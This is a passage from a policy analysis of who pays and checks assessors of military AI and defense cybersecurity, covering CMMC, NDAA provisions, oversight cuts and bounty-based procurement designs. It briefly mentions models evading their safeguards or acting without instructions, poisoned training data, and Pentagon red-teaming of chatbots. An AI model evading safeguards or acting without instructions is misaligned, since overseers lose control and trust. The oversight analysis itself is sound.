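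Assessors are scarce, which affects their incentives as well as waiting times. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) puts the number of assessment firms at about 100 in May 2026. If 80,000 contractors each needed a certificate every three years, each firm would need to complete about 270 assessments a year, or roughly five a week. An assessor with that many companies waiting loses little by failing one of them, so *B*, the profit that depends on a favorable verdict, is small. The experts Host interviewed want thousands of assessors, to shorten the queue and lower fees. But firms would then have to compete for clients, and a reputation for leniency would be worth more.

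### How results are checked

A reviewer from the same firm but outside the assessment team checks each assessment before the firm uploads it to a Pentagon database. The firm must also submit its planning material and keep its working papers for six years, according to eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*. These rules make assessor shopping harder than in the credit-rating market, because the Pentagon should have a record of any assessment that started but went badly. A company seeking certification can still sound out several firms before it signs with one, and those conversations need not appear in the database.

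A company that disagrees with its result can appeal to the firm that assessed it and then to the Cyber AB. Appeals mostly correct verdicts that are too harsh, since a company that passes by mistake has no reason to complain. The Pentagon can send its own team to reassess a certified company, but unlike the Gujarat experiment, the rules do not require it to recheck a fixed share of certificates.

A company that falls short on some requirements may also receive conditional status instead of failing, with a second assessment after it fixes the shortfalls. An assessor who wants to keep a client therefore has less need to give a false pass. If the conditional status expires first, the company cannot win further contracts that require certification for that system, according to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile.

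The inspector general's January 2025 audit found weaknesses in how the Cyber AB had approved assessment firms. Auditors reviewed 11 of the 48 firms authorized by September 2023. For four of them, the Cyber AB had not verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. For two, it could not produce a signed agreement and code of conduct, which it needed to enforce the removal of a firm that broke the rules. It had also accepted a matching company email address as proof that an assessor worked for a firm, although the address could remain active after the person left. The auditors did not choose the 11 firms at random, and they examined the firms' credentials rather than the accuracy of their certificates.

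The auditors also watched government assessors examine three firms that wanted to join the program, and concluded that two should have failed. One had no set period after which it disabled unused accounts, but the government team passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared ones. The firms did not pay the government team for a verdict, so assessors can evidently interpret a requirement generously even without a fee at stake. These were also written requirements that an assessor marks as met or not met, which should leave less room for interpretation than the term "light haze" in the drone camera's contract.

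The inspector general attributed the approval failures to the lack of any Pentagon process for checking the Cyber AB's work, and recommended creating one. When the audit came out, the Pentagon had not agreed and planned to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with an international standard for accreditation bodies.

### The cost of a false statement

A senior official at each contractor has to affirm every year that the company complies. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim to the government, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the damages, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives them a reason to expose fraud.

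Fuentes and colleagues describe two recent settlements. One company paid $4.6 million after submitting inflated security scores, and another paid $875,000 over missing security measures and false scores. Both cases concerned contractors' own reports to the government, so they show that some self-assessments are wrong but not how often outside assessors pass companies that should fail. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

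Fuentes and colleagues point out that passing an outside assessment would help a company defend itself against such a claim. A pass from a lenient assessor might help almost as much as one from a strict assessor, unless a court examined how the assessor had reached the decision.

### The 2026 suspension

The Pentagon suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline and that the cost was driving small companies away. In March, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had already criticized the Pentagon for not planning for outside problems that could impede the program.

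The assessment fee is only part of the cost to companies. The US Small Business Administration puts the total at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Fuentes and colleagues put the first-year cost of meeting the security requirements, excluding the assessment, at $148,200 for a small company and $543,400 for a larger one. With the $105,000 assessment added, the fee is about 41% of the small company's total and 16% of the larger one's. The suspension saves companies the fee, but they still have to meet the 110 requirements.

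During the suspension, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments, according to the DoD CIO. Lawyers disagree about whether a program office can still insist on an outside assessor. Fuentes and colleagues say it can, at its discretion, while Pillsbury, another law firm, says program managers can now require no more than self-assessments.

A task force had 60 days to review the whole program. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half favored the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That majority is weak evidence about the program's value because the Pentagon had asked the contractors who would have to pay for it. Assessment firms, which stood to lose business, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that its suppliers followed the rules. By October 27 the task force had outlined several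 short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Section 1513 and the security of military AI

Congress had chosen CMMC as a foundation for AI security rules seven months before the suspension. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a provision of the annual defense policy act, orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover threats such as poisoned training data, tampering, model theft and disloyal staff, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must build it, as far as feasible, by extending existing frameworks, including CMMC. It must then change its procurement rules to require compliance from companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the military.

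The definition of what companies must protect includes a model's parameters, its training data and the software used to evaluate the model's trustworthiness. An assurance firm that builds testing software for a military AI system might therefore have to meet the security rules itself.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update to Congress, which was due on June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The law firm notes that CMMC also began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense policy act and took years to come into effect. Less than a month after the update was due, the Pentagon suspended the part of CMMC that relied on outside assessors. As of December 2026, the law still calls for AI security rules built on CMMC, but the Pentagon is redesigning CMMC.

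Section 1513 calls for the Pentagon to evaluate commercial platforms for continuously monitoring and assessing AI systems, but it does not specify who should check that companies comply. If the Pentagon attached the AI rules to CMMC in its present form, most companies would assess themselves. If outside assessments return, the existing firms could take on the AI work, but many would need new skills, because an assessor who can check a company's rules for inactive accounts may not know how to look for poisoned images in a training set.

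Even a well-run security assessment would not show that a model performs reliably. The drone camera's vendor could meet all 110 requirements, keep every intruder out of its training data, and still sell software that misses 1 vehicle in 20 in haze. Good security does support one part of the assurance case by making it less likely that someone has altered the model between the test and delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a separate provision, section 1533, under which a Pentagon team is to develop performance standards for AI models.

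### Common Criteria and Cyber Essentials

Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as operating systems and firewalls, is closer to AI testing in that its certificates apply to a particular version of a product, while a CMMC certificate applies to a company's information systems. The vendor pays here too. In the American scheme, it hires an accredited commercial laboratory, but government staff review the laboratory's work and the government issues the certificate. A lenient laboratory's verdict must therefore pass a reviewer whom the vendor does not pay, whereas a CMMC assessor issues the certificate without such a review. Common Criteria still tests security functions, so a certified camera could be poor at detecting trucks.

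Cyber Essentials, a British scheme, is much simpler. It covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. For the standard certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. The Ministry of Defence requires certification for some contracts.

CSIS presents Cyber Essentials as a precedent for AI assurance. The British government is developing a civilian certification scheme for AI assurance, and CSIS proposes that the ministry accept those certificates as a first qualification for defense work, then add its own requirements. The comparison supports reusing a civilian certificate in military contracts, but gives little support for using one to establish how well a complex AI model works, which is far harder to assess than answers to a questionnaire about firewalls.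 CSIS also wants the ministry to be able to buy testing directly from accredited firms, separately from the AI system, which would mean the vendor doesn't pay the tester.

### Whether AI assurance should copy the model

The best argument for vendor-paid certification is that it expands assessment capacity. The number of authorized CMMC firms roughly doubled between September 2023 and May 2026. The Pentagon did not have to hire their staff or pay their fees, although contractors may recover some of the cost through higher prices. The Cyber AB defends this "private-sector, market-based, industry-led approach" as the opposite of bureaucracy. One certificate can also serve for many contracts, so program offices do not each have to repeat the assessment.

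Outside assessors also find problems that companies miss or do not report. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that CMMC assessments uncovered previously unknown violations of export controls, which the assessors had not been hired to find. A vendor-paid assessor also does not depend on the program office for its fee, so it is under less pressure from the office's delivery schedule than an assessor the office has hired.

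However, the company under assessment chooses the firm that assesses it, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of the assessments. The fee also burdens small companies most, including many of the startups that sell military AI. Davies objects to assessments at a single point in time, and told a conference in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security." Her objection is stronger for AI, because a vendor could retrain its model dozens of times during a certificate's three-year term.

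The program's history also suggests that outside assessment is vulnerable to suspension when it delays purchases. The Pentagon spent more than six years developing CMMC, then suspended the outside assessments, citing speed and cost, but kept the security requirements they were meant to verify. A similar rule for AI would need enough qualified assessors before it took effect, or program offices would have the same reason to ask for its suspension.

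## Whether the credit-rating comparison fits military AI

The comparison with credit ratings fits best where a vendor hires its own assessor, as defense companies do for outside CMMC assessments. In most published contracts for testing military AI, a government pays the assessor instead. The two markets can also differ on five other points.

| Point | Ratings of bundled debt before 2008 | Assessments of military AI |
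|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The issuer | Usually the military in published contracts; vendors and primes may also pay, often privately |
| Who chooses the assessor | The issuer | Usually a program office or a central testing body |
| Who sees the verdict | Investors, once the issuer accepts the rating | The customer and selected officials |
| How soon failures show | Usually within a few years, as missed payments | Anywhere from the first day of use to never |
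| How many assessors compete | Three large agencies | Dozens of firms on paper, but fewer with security clearances and defense expertise |
| Who bears the loss | Investors, and later taxpayers | Troops, civilians and taxpayers |

### Payment, choice and competition

An issuer of bundled debt could take its fee to a more lenient rating agency and keep a bad rating from investors. A vendor whose drone camera fails a test commissioned by the army cannot do either. The military customer can instead choose the assessor and discard a bad result, and it may have its own reasons to misuse that power.

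Vendors can still commission their own reports and show the army only the most favorable ones. The credit-rating comparison applies almost unchanged to such a report, even if the army later pays for its own test.

When vendors cannot choose their assessor, competition between assessors matters less and the number of customers each assessor has matters more. A rating agency that offended one of the dozen main arrangers of subprime deals still had the others as customers. An assessor that works only for one country's armed forces has, in effect, a single customer with many offices. If those offices share information about assessors, a firm known for harsh verdicts could lose orders from offices it has never worked for, or gain orders from offices that want accuracy.

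### When failures show and who suffers

Investors hear about a missed bond payment, which has a date and an amount, but a vehicle that the camera misses leaves no mark on the screen. The army may also keep the camera for years before using it in a war, if it ever does, and the vendor may have retrained the software by then, so that the version that fails is no longer the one the assessor tested.

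These delays make a false pass safer for the assessor. In the earlier example, the chance that someone would trace a false pass to the assessor was 10%. If there is only a 40% chance that crews rely on the tested version in serious operations before the vendor replaces it, the chance of exposure falls to 4%. An assessor with £300,000 of profit at stake would then lose by lying only if exposure cost it more than £7.5 million, which could exceed the value of a small firm.

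Some faults show up much sooner than a bond default would. If the camera marked every haystack, operators would notice within hours, and an assessor who had praised its precision would be embarrassed. The credit-rating comparison therefore fits best for failures that users cannot see.

Investors in bundled debt lost their own money, and they could have refused to buy or demanded a higher return. The crews who fly with the camera usually have no say in the choice of assessor, and civilians near a target have none. In this respect the military case is worse than the financial one, because the people who gain from a passing assessment can be less exposed to the harm.

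### A program office that wants a pass

Like an insurer that seeks a generous private rating, a program office gains from a favorable verdict now and suffers only later if the product fails. The office can limit the scope and length of the test, so it rarely needs to ask for a false verdict.

An office can also decline to say what would count as failure. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) describes how the US Army agreed to pay Microsoft up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets. Four years after the 2018 award, an inspector general found that program officials had still not defined the minimum level of user acceptance, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use. A member of Congress later disclosed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least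 one physical impairment.

The headset case is evidence about the buyer. The Army had no standard for user acceptance, so a commercial firm could not have judged the headset against one. Nobody has accused an assessor of bias in the case, and the soldiers' reports did reveal the problem.

An office may also be able to choose a route with less testing. The middle tier of acquisition pathway lets the Pentagon field new equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), staff at the Pentagon's operational test office warned that the armed services could use this pathway to avoid tests that the law requires. The test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, though the low number alone does not show that any service chose the pathway to avoid a test.

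The problem is much older than commercial AI testing. Congress created that office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. According to a letter to the Pentagon from members of the armed services committees, scandals had exposed poor operational testing of weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress made the office report to the secretary of defense and to Congress so that its director would not answer to the people buying the weapons. Changing who pays the assessor would not by itself achieve that separation, since the government was the customer for both the M16 and the Sergeant York.

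### Firms that evaluate AI and also sell it

Scale AI's other business could bias its evaluations in either direction. A firm that hopes to sell a vendor more services has reason to be lenient, but one that sells training data also has reason to be harsh, because each weakness it reports is a chance to sell the images needed to fix it. Advai and Deloitte have a smaller version of the problem, since each also advises the Defence AI Centre.

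Developers of general-purpose models have an even more direct interest when they advise on their own products. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the military under deals worth up to $200 million. They also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers their own future models might bring. According to the contracts, these companies are skilled at such forecasts and know what is coming next, so they can help the Pentagon avoid surprises.

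A developer knows more about its model before release than anyone outside the company, and its early warnings are useful even though it has an interest in the outcome. But it can choose which risks to talk about. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who had criticized the award of these contracts, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts had offered little evidence and tended to emphasize risks that served their interests, such as an AI arms race. Fear of an arms race is a reason to buy more AI, whereas a high error rate in summarizing intelligence reports would be a reason to buy less. Khlaaf called relying on companies to report the risks of their own products a conflict of interest.

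The contracts also commit the companies to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible deployment. In return, the Pentagon could give them benchmark datasets for military uses. Developers need realistic examples to build useful tools, but an assessor would then have to test their models on other data.

None of this amounts to a company certifying its own model. It is harder to tell how the Pentagon checks the companies' advice, because the government blacked out many passages, including the entire "System Oversight" section of a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract.

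### What conflict-of-interest law covers

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government contracts, covers organizational conflicts of interest. A contractor has one if its other activities or relationships might make its advice less than impartial, impair its objectivity or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Lawyers usually distinguish three forms:

- **Impaired objectivity:** an assessor judges the drone camera after selling its vendor the training pictures.
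- **Biased ground rules:** a company helps write the requirements for the camera, then bids to supply it.
- **Unequal access to information:** a firm sees a vendor's secrets while testing its product, then competes against that vendor.

The regulation's long-standing rules require a contracting officer to look for such conflicts before awarding a contract, and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones. A contractor may not evaluate its own products or a competitor's without proper safeguards for objectivity. Common safeguards include separating the staff who test from the staff who sell, or giving the conflicted part of the work to another firm. An agency can waive the rules if it decides applying them would not serve the government's interest.

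These rules suit the testing agreements that JAIC set up with 79 firms, which are ordinary procurement. If a program office ordered a test of a language model from a firm that the model's developer partly owned, the contracting officer would have to consider the tie but would not have to exclude the firm. Outsiders would seldom learn which safeguards the officer chose, because plans for managing conflicts usually contain commercial details and stay private.

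Other transaction agreements are largely exempt from these rules because they are not procurement contracts. The statute on prototype agreements extends the laws against leaking bids and against certain job discussions between officials and bidders, but not the regulation on organizational conflicts. Officials can write similar terms into an agreement, but only if they think to do so and the company accepts. A rival firm also has fewer ways to challenge an award, since GAO hears protests against ordinary contract awards but generally not against awards of other transaction agreements.

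Toh and Gledhill cite a GAO finding that the Pentagon's awards under these exempt agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Scale's $500 million arrangement is one of these agreements, and the Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as another. Ordinary procurement rules would have required an officer to ask whether a developer paid to forecast the risks of its own models could be objective. But even those rules treat the head start a company gains by developing a product as unavoidable and not unfair.

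A separate US statute on operational testing is stricter. A company that helped develop a system generally may not help set the criteria for evaluating it in operational tests. On major programs, the contractor's employees may not help run those tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat. The statute would not cover a test that an office commissioned of a language model before deciding whether to buy the model.

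Neither the regulation nor the statute covers the two situations that matter most for this comparison. The first is a private agreement between a vendor and its assessor. This is not a government contract, so the regulation does not apply to it unless the military makes it a condition of purchase. The second is a firm that softens its report to please the program office that hired it. Conflict-of-interest law covers a contractor's outside interests, and such a firm may have none.

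### Whether government testers can check commercial ones

DOT&E would be an obvious candidate to check commercial assessments, but the Pentagon cut it sharply in 2025. In a May 27 memo, Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of the best systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The memo put the savings at more than $300 million a year. CBS News reported that the office cost about $377 million a year to run, so the savings would be about four-fifths of its budget.

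A second layer of review takes time, and the armed services have their own testers, so the official argument has some basis, but the Pentagon has published too little to make it easy to evaluate. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not say who had carried out the review or how they had arrived at the staffing level and the savings. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 said that the Pentagon had still not provided the analysis that Congress had required. They want him to reverse the cuts.

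GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the effects and lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The lawmakers cite a different GAO figure, 126, for the starting number. The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff shortages cannot account for all of that drop, because the reasons for removing programs included cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

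According to the table, there were about three programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and just under four in January 2026. The increase was small partly because the office oversaw fewer programs, and the ratio does not reflect the loss of expertise. According to GAO, as quoted by the Office of Senator Warren, some staff took on more programs, programs in areas of warfare they did not know well, or both. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

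The memo also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that analyzed test results and managed the data. Staff had no access to the central store of test data for about two months. The institute runs a federally funded research and development center, and such centers must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. The Pentagon therefore lost outside analysts who had less reason than most commercial firms to please a vendor.

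Congress has tried to limit the damage. The fiscal 2026 defense policy act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, including funding for research centers of this kind. Section 1507 of the act bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber testing teams that support operational tests without first certifying specified facts to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

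To check a commercial report on the drone camera, a government tester would need someone who could question the mix of haze, look for copied training pictures and repeat some of the measurements. DOT&E has called for the department to recruit and train more testers with AI and software skills. A tester who arrives after the program office has signed the contract may also be unable to get the data needed for a check. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

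Britain has clearer rules for AI than for who should check the firms that assess it. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, sets out what teams must demonstrate about a system. But the staff shortages that interviewees described to Karner and colleagues also make it harder for the ministry to judge outside firms' reports. Advice from Deloitte can partly make up for those shortages, but the ministry then has to judge that advice too.

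### The model assessment team and the pending bills

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act could give American officials a common standard for judging both AI models and reports about them. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025), the Pentagon had to form a cross-department team by June 1, 2026. By June 1, 2027, the team has to complete a framework that includes performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and rules on how long a validation lasts. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

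The framework would make lenient assessments easier to spot, because every assessor would have to apply the same procedure. It must also scale the level of assessment to the risk of each use. But the law does not specify who will run the tests, and it does not require anyone outside the program to recheck them.

The team's membership may matter as much as its procedures. The law puts the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge, and that officer's office signed the 2025 contracts with the four developers. The members include the officials who lead buying for each armed service. The law does not name DOT&E as a member, although the secretary may add it. The team's stated purpose covers both evaluation and "enablement of the rapid development or procurement" of models. Including buyers makes sense because they know what they need from a test, but a team led by a buyer has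 some of the same mixed motives as a program office.

The duty to assess covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year in the department and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious harm. An AI system still in development does not count. The drone camera could therefore fall outside the requirement if only 300 people used it, even if many lives depended on it. The results go to Congress in briefings, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

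A bill introduced in the Senate would rely on the companies instead. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want to require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to describe their security measures, who can access their models' parameters, and any worrying behavior, such as a model evading its safeguards or acting without instructions. Each company would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and serious weaknesses within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that its information is still accurate.

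Prompt reports would make failures harder to hide, giving assessors more reason to be accurate. But the company would decide what it had discovered and when a problem was serious, so a careless company would have less to report than a diligent one. The threshold would also leave out many small vendors, probably including the maker of a drone camera. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on October 8, 2026.

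The annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 could change the testing rules again, but its passage has been unusually difficult. The House approved it 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill that had stalled in the Senate. A motion to bring the Senate's own version of the defense bill to the floor failed, 50 to 46. As of September 18, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending and oversight.

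### How secrecy weakens reputation

An assessor's reputation can restrain it only if future customers learn about its mistakes, but the public does not have to. A central military office could discipline assessors as effectively as press coverage could by keeping a classified record of which ones had passed systems that later failed. But one program office may not know what another has discovered, and an allied government may know even less.

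Public information about military tests has also become scarcer. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, which posted copies on its own site. The lawmakers noted in their letter that these reports were all unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version even when the main report is classified. Most of the reports concern conventional weapons, but they let outsiders compare what a program had promised with what testers found. Without them, it is harder to tell whether a commercial firm's favorable verdict matched the government's results.

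Explaining a failure can take months even when it is known around the world. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part, according to The Intercept. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

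No public evidence connects any assessor with the strike. Almost nine months later, outsiders still could not tell how much the data, the software, its operators or their commanders had contributed. If an assessor had approved a component that failed, its other customers could not have known, and a company whose product worked could not prove it. Armed forces have good reasons to keep secret how they choose targets, but this secrecy means that assessors gain or lose reputation for their work slowly, if at all.

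### The case for commercial assessors

The best argument for commercial assessors is that the realistic alternative is often less testing. Both governments are short of testers and want to field AI faster. A commercial firm can hire engineers at market salaries, and it can build a testing tool once and use it for many customers. Even an assessor with some reason to be lenient would probably find and report a large fault, such as a drone camera missing half the vehicles in haze, because hiding it would be difficult and risky.

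Outsiders can also be more independent than officials. A junior officer who reports that a favored system does not work may have to serve under the people who favored it. A firm with clients in banking, policing and several armed forces can afford to lose one program office's business. Officials are not always strict either, as the inspector general's CMMC audit showed.

Organizers of public competitions also published unfavorable results despite taking industry money, and electrical safety laboratories earned buyers' trust despite being funded by industry. But in both cases, other people could see the results or check the products, and detailed rules limited how far a tester could distort a finding. The argument for commercial assessors is therefore stronger when they add to government testing than when officials use them to justify cutting it.

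### Which parts of the comparison hold

The comparison holds for reports that vendors commission, because a vendor can choose the assessor, hide bad results and offer repeat business, as issuers of bundled debt could. It holds less well when a program office pays. The vendor then loses its power over the assessor, but the office has much the same power and often wants the same result. The comparison is of little use for a central testing body with no delivery date to meet, because such a body has little in common with an issuer.

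Reputation looks like a weaker check on military AI assessors than on credit-rating agencies. Investors could eventually count defaults, and economists used those counts to show which ratings had been too generous. The equivalent counts for military AI are either secret or do not exist. But financial rules before 2008 included reliance on ratings, whereas no general rule yet obliges American or British officials to accept a commercial assessor's pass on an AI system's performance, so they have more freedom to discount a weak report.

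As of early December 2026, no public record appears to document a biased verdict on military AI by a commercial assessor. Companies have paid settlements over inflated cybersecurity scores, but they had scored themselves. Tests exposed the poor performance of the Air Force's targeting software and the Army's headset.

This absence is only weak evidence that assessors have been honest. In Gujarat, researchers could measure the auditors' false reporting only after engineering colleges repeated the readings. To learn whether commercial assessors of military AI are accurate, someone with access to their reports would have to retest a sample of the systems they passed.

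## Procurement rules that could reward finding failures

An assessor gains by passing a bad system when the profit it would lose by failing the system (*B*) exceeds the chance of exposure (*q*) times the loss exposure would cause (*L*), or *B* > *qL*. Procurement rules can lower *B*, raise *q* or *L*, or pay the assessor for finding the fault. Other rules affect the vendor and the program office, which control much of what the assessor sees. Militaries have little experience using such rules for AI, so most of the evidence comes from computer security and other industries.

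American and British buyers could write most of these rules into contracts today. The main exceptions are a compulsory levy on vendors and an official with the legal power to block a purchase, which would probably need legislation.

### Assigned assessors and a common fund

A central military office could keep a list of qualified firms and randomly assign one to each AI system, excluding firms with ties to the vendor. Neither the vendor nor the program office could then reward a lenient firm with more work. Random assignment was one of several changes that together cut false pollution reports in Gujarat by about 80%. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have credit raters assigned, but the proposal never became law.

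The office could pay the firms from a common fund at a published rate. If every program office paid 1% of the value of its AI contracts into the fund, contracts worth £600 million would cover 40 assessments at £150,000 each. A program office would pay the same amount even if it skipped a test.

Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy on industry could greatly expand AI auditing. They also see promise in having audits paid for by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. That arrangement would suit banks better than armies, since governments usually bear their own military losses.

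A program office could get around random assignment by writing a requirement so narrow that only its favorite firm qualifies. A vendor could object to one assessor after another until it gets a lenient one. The central office could limit each side to one objection and require the reasons to be recorded, but it would still have little choice if only two or three firms have the necessary clearances.

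The Pentagon could move the choice of assessor to a central office without a new statute. A lottery might conflict with American competition rules, which generally give qualified firms a chance to bid for larger orders, so the office might have to hold a competition for places on the list of assessors and then rotate the work among them. A levy on vendors would be harder to set up, because American agencies generally have to hand money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it, and a British levy would also need legislation. Either government could instead fill the fund from its existing defense budget.

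### Fees for verified failures

A buyer could also pay more when an assessor finds more:

fee = base fee + sum of (payment for each severity level × distinct verified failures at that level)

Suppose an assessor receives a base fee of £80,000, plus £20,000 for each critical failure it finds, £5,000 for each serious one and nothing for minor ones. An assessor that finds one critical failure and three serious ones earns £115,000. The base fee has to cover the cost of testing a good system carefully, or firms would avoid testing products they expected to pass.

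Payments of this size would not outweigh the gain from keeping a valuable client. In the earlier example, an assessor could expect to gain £100,000 by passing a bad camera, so an extra £35,000 for reporting the failures would still leave lying more profitable. If random assignment cut *B* from £300,000 to £220,000, the gain from lying would fall to £20,000, and the £35,000 would make honest reporting more profitable. Failure fees therefore work best alongside rules that reduce the assessor's dependence on future work from the same client.

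Assessors could inflate their fees by splitting one fault into several. For example, they might report a camera's weakness in haze as separate failures on white vans, gray vans and trucks. Paying for each underlying cause would help, with a government engineer deciding whether one repair would fix all the reported failures. Assessors could also search for failures in conditions outside the system's operating domain, so the contract has to define which conditions count.

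For a learned system, the buyer also has to define a failure. The contract for the camera permits 1 miss in 100, so anyone with enough footage can find a missed vehicle. A better rule would pay the assessor for finding a pattern of misses. The assessor would name a condition in advance, such as low sun over gravel, and be paid if the software then missed more than 5 of 100 new, independent vehicles in that condition. Software with a 1% miss rate there would fail this test less than 1 time in 1,000.

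An assessor looking for failures will choose difficult scenes, so its results will overstate the overall miss rate. The buyer therefore needs a separate test on a representative sample, preferably paid for with a flat fee. American procurement rules already allow incentive fees tied to performance, and the UK Ministry of Defence could agree similar terms.

### What military bounties have found

Since 2016, the Pentagon has run bug bounties, which pay outside hackers for each valid security flaw they report. The Belfer Center's *Pentagon's first bug bounty exceeded all expectations* reproduces an account of the pilot by Ash Carter, then secretary of defense. The Pentagon invited more than 1,400 hackers to examine several of its websites, and over 250 of them filed at least one report. Of 1,189 reports, 138 described valid flaws that nobody had already reported. The Pentagon fixed all 138 within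 about a month of the pilot's end.

The pilot cost $150,000. About half went to the hackers, or roughly $540 per flaw. Carter estimated that an ordinary security audit would have cost more than $1 million. Nobody ran such an audit on the same websites, so it is unclear whether the bounty found as many flaws as an audit would have.

Later bounties covered more sensitive systems. According to Defense Daily's *Latest ‘Hack the Pentagon’ Results Show Flaws In DoD Travel System*, 19 hackers found 65 unique flaws in the Pentagon's travel-booking software, 28 of them highly severe or critical. HSToday's *Cyber Command’s Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities* reports that hackers in a bounty on the Pentagon's remote-access systems found 1 critical flaw, 9 of high severity and 21 of medium or low severity.

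The Pentagon ran a week-long bug bounty in July 2022 that offered money only for high and critical flaws. Nearly 270 researchers filed 648 reports, of which 349 were actionable, according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*. The Pentagon paid $110,000, including $75,000 in bounties, or about $315 per actionable report. The DoD Cyber Crime Center has also processed more than 50,000 unpaid reports through a permanent disclosure program that opened in November 2016.

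The Pentagon has tried similar methods on AI. Its first AI bias bounty ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, with $24,000 in prizes, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Participants looked for cases in which an open-source chatbot showed bias against legally protected groups in situations relevant to the military. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a prize round, according to a participant's account, securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. That rule rewarded speed and quantity, so someone who quickly found five small problems could qualify ahead of someone who spent the same time on a single serious one.

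Another pilot used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, to test language models for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* notes that an earlier exercise in the series offered a financial bounty, and that people also join to try new technology and improve tools they may later use. The 800 findings were only potential faults, so they cannot be compared directly with the 138 confirmed flaws of 2016.

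Together, these exercises are good evidence that modest payments and open invitations produce many findings, but they don't show what share of the faults participants missed.

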